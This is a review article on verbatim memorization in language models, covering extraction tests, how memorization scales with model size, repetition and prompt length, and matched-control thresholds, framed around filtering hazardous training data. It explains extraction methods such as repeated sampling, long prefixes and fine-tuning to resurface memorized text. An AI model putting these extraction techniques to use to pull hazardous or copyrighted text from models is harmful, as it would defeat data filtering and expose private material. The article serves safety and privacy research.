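# Verbatim memorization in large language models: how it scales, and what it implies for filtering hazardous training data

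## What memorization and extraction mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a corpus of text, much of it from the web, and the model can then reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call verbatim memorization. Privacy and copyright have driven most of the research on it, because a memorized passage may be someone's phone number or a chapter of a copyrighted novel. Memorization also matters for safety, because a corpus of trillions of words may well include a few documents that would help someone build a weapon. Developers can try to remove such documents before training, which is called data filtering, but a filter will probably miss some. They therefore need to know whether a model will memorize the dangerous documents that remain, and whether removing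 most of them is enough.

The answers depend on what it means for a model to "keep" a document, which can refer to several things that don't always occur together.

### Training and what it leaves in the model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. At each position in a training passage, the loss measures how bad the model's prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time to reduce the average loss.

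This procedure does not require the model to store its corpus. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of the phrase "The dog barked at the", after which a trained model may rate "cat" above "chair" or "moon". Thousands of sentences about dogs support that prediction, and the model does not have to store any one of them. Learning grammar and common phrases lowers the loss across the whole corpus, whereas memorizing one rare paragraph lowers it only on that paragraph, so a model can achieve a low loss while storing very little of its training text verbatim. However, general patterns cannot predict some tokens, such as a surname or a serial number, and the loss on those falls only if the parameters encode something about that particular text.

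A model can encode far more of one document than of another. Lemley and Cooper prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back a near-exact copy of the entire book. The same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in the training data, produced only plausible invented text. But that text named the book's hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned, so the model had retained something about the novel even though it could not reproduce it from that prompt.

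A passage is memorized if the model's parameters encode information about that specific passage, so that the model gives it a higher probability than its general predictability would explain. Extraction means getting the model to output a memorized passage by prompting it. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs; only memorized text can be extracted, but much of it is hard to extract. Both differ from being able to use the knowledge in a passage, for instance to answer a question about it.

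*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recall the facts they encode, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original text leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which gave the answer and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. With such reasoning, models recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not produce directly. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks to show it had encoded a fact, but had to answer all four questions to show it knew the fact. The scoring explains less well why obscure facts trailed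 popular ones by a few points on encoding but often by more than 25 points on recall.

The usable knowledge in a hazardous document matters most, because a person who wants help with a weapon does not need the original wording. A model might recite a protocol but fail to answer questions about it, or explain a protocol that it cannot reproduce verbatim. Still, most of the quantitative evidence concerns verbatim text, which is far easier to score.

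### The standard test

The most direct definition of memorization is counterfactual. It compares the predictions of a model trained with a passage to those of a model trained without it. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents this definition alongside several others and notes that retraining a model for each passage is too expensive to be practical. Because researchers also cannot yet locate a given paragraph in a model's weights, they mostly prompt finished models and examine the output.

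*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition that much of this work builds on. A string is "extractable with k tokens of context" if it follows some k-token string in the training data, and the model outputs it when prompted with that k-token string under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If "555-6789" is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context.

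The test commonly uses 100-token passages from the training data. The researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, and lets it generate 50 more by greedy decoding. The passage counts as extracted only if the generated tokens exactly match its last 50 tokens, the suffix. Repeating this over thousands of passages gives an extraction rate. These lengths are conventions, and they vary between studies. Carlini and colleagues kept the 50-token suffix and tried prefixes of up to 450 tokens, while other groups have used 32 tokens for each part.

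The suffix has to be long because a capable model can complete a short phrase it has never seen. Cooper gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 words, as the field's minimum for a claim of extraction. The word count depends on the text, and 50 tokens averaged only 25 words in the corpus that Carlini and colleagues used, which includes a good deal of source code. Even a match of 50 tokens needs to be compared with results from the same test on similar text that the model never saw.

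### From a yes or no to a probability

Greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a passage that the model has memorized almost perfectly. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B, an open model with a public training corpus. The model's top choice was correct for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but the correct 37th token ranked second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token and diverged from the passage, which counted as a failure. If it had chosen the correct token there, the model's top choice would have been correct for every later token as well.

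Ordinary users seldom get greedy decoding because deployed models usually sample, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability, often from a shortlist of the most likely tokens. When the model sampled from the 40 most likely tokens, 16.2% of attempts reproduced the full passage that greedy decoding missed.

That percentage is the passage's generation probability, the chance that the model outputs the exact suffix in one attempt. It is a product over the tokens:

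p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each factor is the probability of the correct token given the prefix and all the correct tokens before it. The product can be much smaller than any single factor. If every factor is 0.99, p is about 0.61; at 0.9 it is about 0.005, and at 0.2 it is around 10⁻³⁵. A researcher who has the passage can get every factor by running the model once over the known text, without sampling. This makes it possible to measure probabilities far too small to observe by generating text.

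From p follows the chance of success over repeated attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Turned round, the number of attempts needed for a chance c of success is

n ≥ log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

For a passage with p = 0.001, the formula gives log 0.05 / log 0.999, or about 3,000 attempts, for a 95% chance of extraction. A thousand attempts give only a 63% chance. The Pythia passage, at 16.2%, needs 17 attempts to reach 95%. For a 50-token suffix, p = 0.001 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.87 per token, so the model can assign the right token a high probability at nearly every step and still produce the exact text only once in a thousand tries.

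Hayes and colleagues tested both greedy decoding and repeated sampling on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a collection of corporate mail that is part of Pythia's training data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages, and repeated sampling extracted as much as 9.04%. But if extraction means at least an even chance of getting the passage, sampling needed more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate. The greedy rate therefore understates what a persistent attacker can extract and may overstate what a casual user will encounter. It can also rank models in the wrong order. Greedy decoding extracted more from Pythia 1B than from the similar GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted less from Pythia at every number of attempts the study compared.

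In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose calling a memorized passage extractable only if a realistic number of attempts would almost certainly produce it. Some of the book passages they class as memorized, based on matched comparisons, have generation probabilities as low as 10⁻²¹ for the prompt tested. At a thousand attempts a second, a 95% chance of seeing one would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage has left a measurable trace in the model, but no one will extract it by sampling from that prompt.

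### Counting copies

How well a model holds a passage depends heavily on how often the passage came up in training. The duplication count is the number of times the same passage occurs in the corpus. An exposure is one occasion during training on which the model sees the passage, so a passage with four copies in a corpus that the developer runs through twice has eight exposures. (Older privacy research uses "exposure" for something else, a score based on how highly a model ranks a planted secret among the alternatives.)

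A passage's duplication count depends on what counts as a repeat. Carlini and colleagues searched for exact repeats. *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models* (Duan, Khona and colleagues, 2025) took a 64-token target and counted any training example that matched it for at least 30 tokens. An exact search misses near-duplicates, passages that differ only in small changes of wording or format. Cooper and colleagues treat a near-duplicate of a training passage as part of the training data, which is reasonable because the model has seen the content. A dangerous protocol that occurs once by an exact count may have several lightly edited copies on other sites, which a developer who searched only for the original wording would miss.

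### What a failed extraction shows

When extraction fails, the model may not have memorized the passage, or the test may have failed to elicit it. When Carlini and colleagues lengthened the prefix from 50 tokens to 450, the share of passages they could extract from their largest model about doubled. The format of training and testing also matters. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (von Arx and Dieudonné, 2026) compared ordinary models with models that had also learned to supply a missing stretch from the text on both sides of it. Given a prefix, the fill-in models more often recovered short or partly matching spans, while the ordinary models more often gave high confidence to long exact continuations. A test at a single length could easily miss this difference.

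An exact-match rule also excludes suffixes that the model gets almost entirely right. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count how many tokens in a suffix are not the model's top choice, and their decoding method can sometimes correct one or two such errors using a second model. They describe about 90% of training sequences as partially memorized. That figure should not be read as a memorization rate, because their suffixes are only 10 tokens long and a good model will get several of 10 tokens right in text it has never seen.

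Whether a passage counts as memorized can also depend on when the model is tested. Duan and colleagues followed individual passages through successive saved versions of Pythia 1B, choosing complex passages that appeared only once in the training data. Most were not memorized at any of the points compared. Some, however, seemed forgotten in one version and reappeared in a later one with no new exposure, which Duan and colleagues call latent memorization. Adding random noise to the parameters could also bring such passages back. But the training data may have contained near-copies of some of these passages, since one printed example is a blog's disclaimer and another is an automatic message from an Ubuntu chat channel, and such boilerplate recurs across the web with small changes. Duan and colleagues repeated the analysis after removing passages with a match of 30 tokens or more, but that check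 would miss shorter stretches of stock phrasing.

Further training can also bring out memorized text. Cooper describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's public interface to fine-tune ChatGPT (train it a little more on new data) and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had memorized in its original training. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) reports a related effect for facts. In some settings, fine-tuning on new facts first hid the old ones and then, as it continued, restored them without showing the model the old material again. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, so a developer who tests only the released version can miss text that users could extract after fine-tuning it.

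## How memorization grows with model size, repetition and prompt length

Researchers need a model's training corpus to measure how much of it the model has memorized, and few developers publish theirs. The evidence on scaling therefore comes mostly from a few open model families, which researchers test after training. These tests can show that extraction rates are higher for larger models or for passages with more copies. They provide weaker evidence about causes, because heavily repeated text also tends to be unusual in other ways, as with software licences and website notices.

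### Three trends in GPT-Neo

Carlini and colleagues made the first large measurement in 2022. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of web pages, books and source code. Running the extraction test on the whole Pile would have taken more than 30 years on one graphics processor, so they drew two samples. In the uniform sample, every passage had the same chance of selection. Such a sample contains almost no highly repeated text, so they also built a balanced one, with 1,000 passages for each combination of passage length and repetition band (for example, passages that occur 6 to 8 times in the Pile, or 724 to 861 times).

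On the balanced sample, the share of passages that a model reproduced rose almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of its size, by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The share also rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a passage. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, and did so more often as the number rose towards 900. Longer prompts increased the share too, again with the logarithm of their length. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after 450 tokens.

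Larger models predict all text better, which could in principle explain the size trend without any memorization. To test this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model family trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and its rate hardly rose with model size. The passages it completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. The 34-point gap is far too large for a modest difference in predictive skill to explain.

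### What the 19 points describe

The slope of 19 points per tenfold increase in parameters comes from the balanced sample, which vastly overrepresents heavily repeated passages. Carlini and colleagues warn that the absolute rates in that sample mean little. On the uniform sample, with 950 tokens of prompt, the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4% of passages and the largest, with 48 times as many parameters, completed 7%. That is roughly 1.8 points per tenfold increase, about a tenth of the slope on the balanced sample. The two samples differ less in relative terms, since the rate rose about 1.75-fold on the uniform sample and about 2.5-fold on the balanced one.

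The straight line also can't continue for long. Starting from 40% at 1.3 billion parameters, it gives

share (%) ≈ 40 + 19 × log₁₀(N / 1.3 billion)

where N is the number of parameters. The share reaches 100% when the logarithm equals 60/19, or about 3.16, which puts N near 1.9 trillion. Carlini and colleagues noted that the largest models of their day already had more than 200 times the parameters of their 6-billion model, and at that size the line gives about 96%. At the other end it predicts no memorization at all below about 10 million parameters. The true curve must bend somewhere, and four models spanning a 48-fold range of sizes cannot show where.

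The estimate that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the Pile is more useful for judging the average passage. The estimate includes only text that this model could complete and GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, could not. One percent of the Pile is about 8 gigabytes, whereas an earlier attack on GPT-2, which did not use training passages as prompts, found only 600 memorized examples. But the 1% figure is for one model and one corpus, and Lemley and Cooper put earlier estimates of the memorized share between 0.1% and 10%, depending on the procedure, model and dataset.

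The passages that all four GPT-Neo models could reproduce were mostly code snippets, open-source licences and similar boilerplate. Larger models mostly added to what smaller ones had memorized. Of the 4,812 passages that the 125-million-parameter model reproduced, the 6-billion-parameter model missed only 293. It missed some of those because it was better at language. For example, one web page in the Pile cuts "United Kingdom" off at "United Kingdo". The smallest model copied the error, while the two largest corrected it, which the exact-match rule counts as a failure to extract.

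### Where the pattern broke

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on three other sets of models. Larger models also memorized more in T5 and OPT, the two families with models of several sizes, but the amount of memorization and the effect of repetition varied widely.

T5 is a family of Google models trained to fill in missing tokens rather than continue a text. Their training corpus, C4, consists of cleaned English web pages. A passage counted as memorized if T5 could restore all the missing tokens when a random 15% were removed. Larger T5 models memorized more, but at around a tenth of GPT-Neo's rates. Among passages with 100 copies, the 3-billion-parameter T5 model memorized 3.5%, compared with 53.6% for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model.

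In T5, memorization did not always increase with the number of copies. The model memorized at least 6.2% of passages with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196, a difference too large to be chance. Most passages in the first group consisted mainly of blank space, which is easy to predict.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported a more general version of this effect in *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization*. They grouped passages by how many edits separated the model's output from the true text, then pooled the tokens in each group and calculated their entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable they are. The groups that models reproduced most closely had the lowest entropy, with correlations above 0.9 in OLMo, OLMo 2, OpenLLaMA and Pythia, four model families with public training data. The correlation was only about 0.6 for individual passages,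 so entropy is a poor guide to how well a model will memorize any one document. Still, the result means that repetition counts alone are not a good guide either, since a technical protocol full of unusual names and quantities should be harder to memorize than a licence with the same number of copies.

The C4 comparison used three models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on the original corpus and two on versions deduplicated by different methods. Among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained on that corpus memorized 3.6%, while the model trained without exact duplicates memorized 1.2%. Passages that originally had at least 408 copies were still easier to extract than any others after deduplication, although complete deduplication should have made the original number of copies irrelevant. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the deduplication missed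 near-duplicates.

Meta's OPT models were trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with the Pile. Larger OPT models also memorized more, but the rates were so low that the 66-billion-parameter model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model did. Careful curation may explain this, or OPT may never have seen many of the test passages, since its developers left out parts of the Pile. Without OPT's exact corpus, Carlini and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, so the result is weak evidence that curation reduces memorization.

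### Prompt length

A longer prompt identifies a passage more precisely, because fewer documents share the same 450 tokens than the same 50. Carlini and colleagues found nearly identical memorization rates for passages of 100 to 500 tokens when the prompt length was fixed, so the effect of prompt length does not arise because long documents are easier to memorize. Ordinary prediction does account for part of it. On the uniform sample from the Pile, GPT-2 XL was almost twice as accurate with 950 tokens of prompt as with 50, although it was not trained on the Pile. A rate measured with long prompts therefore needs a baseline measured with prompts of the same length.

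Newer models show the same trend. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and OLMo 2 7B on 50,000 passages from the web portion of the Pile. In all three models, lengthening the prompt from 32 to 64 and then 128 tokens raised the probability of the 32-token suffix. The passages came from the Pile, not the models' own training corpora, so some of this increase may again reflect better prediction rather than memorization.

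They also placed an unrelated or loosely related document in front of the prompt, much as a chatbot with a search tool would. The added text pushed passages below their threshold more often than above it, and its effect shrank as the prompt grew longer. The threshold was lenient, at about one success in nine million attempts, and most passages that crossed it in either direction were already close to it.

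A model may need very little prompting to reproduce a passage it has firmly memorized. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) took passages that models could complete from 32 tokens and looked for the shortest prompt that still worked. For Pythia and StarCoder, a model family trained on source code, 16 tokens or fewer were often enough.

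The right prompt length for testing whether a model has memorized a hazardous document depends on the purpose of the test. A developer has the corpus, and can best find out what the model has stored by prompting it with hundreds of tokens from the document. Someone looking for a weapons protocol usually doesn't already have most of the text, so a test with long prompts will overstate what that person could extract.

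### Forecasting what a large model will memorize

Before paying for a large training run, a developer might train a small model on the same data to predict which passages the large one will memorize. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this approach on Pythia, another EleutherAI family. Every Pythia model was trained on the Pile in the same order, which makes the models unusually easy to compare. In the extraction test, run with a 32-token prefix and a 32-token suffix, the largest model, Pythia 12B, had memorized 1.62% of its training sequences.

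The passages memorized by each smaller or partly trained model then served as a prediction of what Pythia 12B would memorize. Precision is the share of predicted passages that Pythia 12B did memorize. Recall is the share of Pythia 12B's memorized passages that were predicted.

| Model used as the forecast | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 92.6% | 55.4% |
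| Pythia 6.9B | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| Pythia 12B after 16% of training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| Pythia 12B after 58% of training | 91.1% | 71.1% |
| Pythia 12B after 86% of training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

(The last three rows cover only passages from the first 16% of the training data. An early draft of the paper gave much higher recall for partly trained models because of a coding error.)

If a small model memorizes a passage, the large one almost certainly will too, but the small model can miss many passages that the large one memorizes. Pythia 1.4B missed nearly half of what Pythia 12B memorized, mostly because smaller models memorize less overall. It memorized only 60% as many passages as Pythia 12B (recall divided by precision), so its recall could not have exceeded 60% even if Pythia 12B had memorized all the same passages.

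For safety, recall matters more than precision. A false alarm wastes an inexpensive trial model, whereas a missed passage may be discovered only after the expensive run is over. A clean result also gives little reassurance. Pythia 12B memorized a random training sequence with a probability of 1.62%, and the probability was still about 0.7% for a sequence that Pythia 1.4B had not memorized.

Testing a large model partway through training gave no better forecast than training a smaller model with the same computing power. After 16% of its training, Pythia 12B had memorized only half of the early passages that it would have memorized by the end. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) also found that much of the memorization in Pythia 1B happens early, but high recall came only near the end of training. Biderman and colleagues found that if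 a developer uses more than about a tenth of the final run's computing power on the forecast, the best choice is the smallest model that can use that much. They also suggest placing the worrying passages early in the training data so that a short trial run will include them.

This approach suits text that a developer wants to train on but not reproduce, such as copyrighted books. It is much less useful for hazardous documents, because a developer who could list them would delete them, and nobody can run the test on documents that a filter has missed. A trial run could at most provide an estimate based on harmless documents of a similar kind and rarity.

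### Newer open models

The widest recent comparison is also by Chen and colleagues, who tested 20 models from six families with public training data. They took 300,000 passages from each domain (a source or type of text, such as Wikipedia) of a family's corpus and split each passage into a 32-token prompt and a 32-token suffix. Within every family, larger models memorized more, and the increase was roughly linear in the logarithm of model size. In their counts, the increase was steeper in some families than in others. The table leaves out the sixth family, OLMo 3.

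| Family | Sizes compared | Passages memorized | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1B to 12B | 8,368 to 10,647 | 27% |
| OLMo 1 | 1B to 7B | 5,785 to 11,287 | 95% |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | 39,219 to 96,284 | 146% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 22,855 to 31,365 | 37% |
| StarCoder | 1B to 7B | 426,831 to 524,708 | 23% |

Raw counts in different rows are not comparable because the corpora have different numbers of domains. The Pythia count barely rose between 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, from 10,531 to 10,647, but this apparent plateau may be a product of the sample. The precision and recall that Biderman and colleagues report, on a far larger set of passages, imply an increase of about 11% between the same two model sizes.

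As models get larger, the number of memorized passages grows faster for prose than for code. From Pythia 1B to 12B, the number of memorized GitHub passages grew by 21%, while the number from general web pages grew by 75%. Between the smallest and largest OpenLLaMA models, the number of memorized code passages also grew by about a fifth, while the number from one large web crawl doubled. Small models have already memorized much of the easy, repetitive material, and the gains from size come increasingly from ordinary writing. This is a safety concern because a hazardous document is more likely to be prose than boilerplate.

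The OLMo 2 models seldom reproduce scientific writing word for word, although the larger ones do so more often. In one sample of about 300,000 passages from academic papers, the 1-billion-parameter model memorized 10 and the 32-billion-parameter model memorized 92, or 0.03%. Technical papers are the closest match to the documents a biosecurity filter would target.

Memorization rates differ much more between model families than within them. They varied by up to a factor of 100, with StarCoder the highest and OLMo 1 the lowest, and more capable families did not necessarily have higher rates. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same sizes. Chen and colleagues attribute this to OLMo 3's larger corpus, but the two families also differ in data and training methods, and only experiments that insert known text can isolate the effect of corpus size. Even with a lower rate, a model trained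 on a larger corpus can memorize as much text in total, or more.

Von Arx and Dieudonné provide a cleaner, though small, test of model size. They trained models of 1 and 3 billion parameters under the same conditions, and the smaller ones reproduced less training text. At 1 billion parameters, exact extraction was so rare that they had to compare partial overlap instead.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* supports the trend on books, with results for 13 models on 40,000 random passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books.

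Average memorization rates were low in this 2025 paper, and larger models generally memorized more. The exception was Microsoft's Phi 4, which has 14 billion parameters but memorized no more than models around half its size. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) uses the same trend to estimate a model's size from how well it predicts famous public-domain texts. Phi 4 suggests that such estimates could be wrong when a developer has selected the training data in an unusual way. Xiong and colleagues list why larger models memorize more as an open question.

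Researchers have studied the repetition trend less closely in newer models. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) divided about 10,000 Pile passages into those that Pythia had memorized and those it had not. Among the memorized passages, the average score rose only from 0.95 with no repetition to 0.99 with 60 repeats. This small increase does not show that repetition matters little, because the comparison included only passages already selected as memorized, and their scores were near the maximum even without repetition.

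### Rates in developers' own reports

Google has published memorization rates for several of its models, but outsiders cannot check them because the corpora are private. The method resembles the uniform sampling of Carlini and colleagues. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes it as running the standard 50-token test on about a million passages spread across the training sources.

Memorization rates have fallen from one model generation to the next. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives much lower rates for Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models than for any earlier Google model in its comparison. Memorization also increased less with model size. The 1-billion-parameter model memorized less than the others, but the 4-, 12- and 27-billion-parameter models differed only marginally. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2 models memorize long passages at a much lower rate than their predecessors.

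Exact matches, however, miss a growing share of memorization. Google also counts approximate memorization, where the output is a near-copy of the training text. This was 1.5 times as common as exact memorization in the first Gemma models and 14 times as common in Gemini 1.5, and the ratio rose again in Gemini 2. The exact rate alone may therefore overstate the improvement.

The lowest published memorization rate is zero, for VaultGemma. Google trained this model with differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single training example can affect it. Tests found no exact or approximate memorization, even though the model used the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. Finding no cases in a million passages is still compatible with a true rate of up to about three in a million, which would allow some 30,000 memorized passages of 100 tokens each in a corpus of a trillion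 tokens. The privacy guarantee is also weaker for text that appears many times, because the combined effect of many copies can be larger than the limit on each one.

*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers Google's latest open models, mentions filtering the training data to reduce "the risk of recitation" but gives no memorization rate, so it is unclear whether the rate has continued to decline.

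## How to tell a memorized passage from a predictable one

A model that completes a passage from its training data may have memorized the passage or predicted it as it would any ordinary text. The GPT-Neo study checked for this informally by giving the same prompts to GPT-2, which had been trained on different text. However, GPT-2 may predict better or worse than the model under test, and the comparison does not establish how probable a passage must be before prediction stops being a plausible explanation. More recent work tests the same model on passages it cannot have seen.

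### Two opposite errors

An extraction study can mistake predictable text for memorized text. In a deliberately absurd test, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B Wikipedia passages and asked it to repeat them word for word. It correctly repeated 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages. Without the second figure, the first might look like extraction on a huge scale.

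A published extraction method has the same weakness, though less obviously. It involves searching for a prompt, often gibberish, that is shorter than a target text and still makes the model produce it. Finding one counts as evidence of memorization. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found such a prompt for a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended, although that prompt contained some of the remark's own words.

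Short targets cause this error in more ordinary tests. Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, examined a common way to check whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions, which is to give it the first part of each question and see whether it supplies the rest. Seven open-weight models received the first 80% of recent contest problems in mathematics. They still exactly completed 6.2% of the problems published after all seven models were released. With only the first 40% or 60% of the text, they completed none. Many of these problems end in a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after a long prompt.

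A completion test can also fail to elicit text that a model has memorized. Earlier work that Anand cites found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, could exactly complete 54.6% of the problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. When Anand ran the same test on a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned, the rate was 2.6%. The fine-tuning may have erased the problems from the model or only made them harder to elicit, and a completion test cannot distinguish the two.

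### Setting a threshold with unseen text

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison with unseen text into a formal test, which they call a matched comparison. It has four steps.

1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test, and fix the procedure in advance, including the model, the prompts, the suffix length and the decoding method.
2. Collect controls, which are passages that the model has not seen but that match the candidates in source, format and length.
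3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α, the share of unseen passages that the test may wrongly call memorized. Give every control a score, usually its generation probability. With N controls, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where K is α × (N + 1) rounded down.
4. Score the candidates in the same way, and call a candidate memorized only if its score is above the threshold.

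With 5,000 controls and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, K is 0.001 × 5,001, which rounds to 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If a candidate were an unseen passage of the same kind as the controls, its score would be equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001 scores. It would exceed the threshold only if it ranked in the top five, which has a probability of 5/5,001, just under 0.1%.

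The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-positive rate it can guarantee is 1/5,001, or 0.02%. The guarantee holds only on average across possible sets of controls. At a chosen rate of 0.1%, the true rate for any one set will usually be between 0.03% and 0.2%.

Anything that makes seen and unseen text equally easy to reproduce also raises the threshold. In the repetition test above, for example, the controls would score as high as the candidates, so no candidate would count as memorized. A candidate below the threshold may still be memorized, because the test limits false positives but does not measure how many memorized passages it misses.

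The test's accuracy depends on the controls. If they are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the test will overestimate memorization. If some controls contain text that was in the training data, as when a new article quotes an old one, the threshold may be too high and the test may underestimate it. Sometimes no closely matched control exists. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a test on his stories has to use other prose. A developer testing for memorized laboratory protocols could have both contaminated and poorly matched controls, since new protocols often reuse standard wording and may describe different techniques.

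### Results on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training corpus is public. The candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prompt was 50 tokens long.

Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes it had seen. The false-positive floor, estimated from how often it reproduced the controls, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction would be expected even in unseen text. For 50-token suffixes, the rate was 0.74%, against a floor of 0.04%. Even that floor is too high, because the only control the model reproduced turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. Prediction without memorization therefore probably adds little to 50-token extraction rates for ordinary prose, although GPT-2's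 6% rate on a sample full of repeated text suggests that it adds more for boilerplate.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no, so it has no threshold to adjust. Cooper and colleagues instead set a threshold on generation probabilities, which let them hold the false-positive rate at 0.1% for both lengths. They sampled from the 40 most likely tokens. The last column gives the share of candidates above the threshold, minus the 0.1% expected by chance.

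| Suffix length | Reproduced by greedy decoding | Floor for greedy decoding | Probability threshold | Memorized, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 0.95 | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.0000089 | 2.64% |

The model could predict some 10-token suffixes almost with certainty without having seen them in training, so a suffix of that length needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized. For a 50-token suffix, a probability of one in 100,000 was enough. Testing 50-token suffixes instead of 10-token ones gave a tenth as many exact reproductions, but more than twice as much memorization that predictability could not explain.

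A few bad controls can greatly change the estimated memorization rate. In a manual check, Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. At the strictest possible setting, removing those 12 raised the estimated rate for 50-token suffixes from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The test also helps determine whether larger models memorize more, since they are better at predicting unseen text too. Cooper and colleagues set a separate threshold for each of three OLMo 2 models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the corrected memorization rate was 7.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 9.1% for the 13-billion model and 11.4% for the 32-billion model. Better prediction alone therefore does not explain the increase with size. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, however, the two larger models had the same rate, 3.7%.

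### Memorized text that nobody could extract

To measure how much of a particular book a model has memorized, Cooper and colleagues used a newer book by the same author as the control. They divided both books into overlapping passages, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token suffix. They removed the newer book's quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, and then used the highest score among its remaining passages as the threshold.

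For Llama 3.1 70B, the thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model memorized the largest share of *The Da Vinci Code* (68.5%), followed by *The Hunger Games* (53.3%) and Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* (31.3%). Joseph Finder's thriller *Killer Instinct* was also in the training data, but only one of its passages exceeded the threshold. A book's presence in the corpus is therefore a poor predictor of how much of it a model will memorize.

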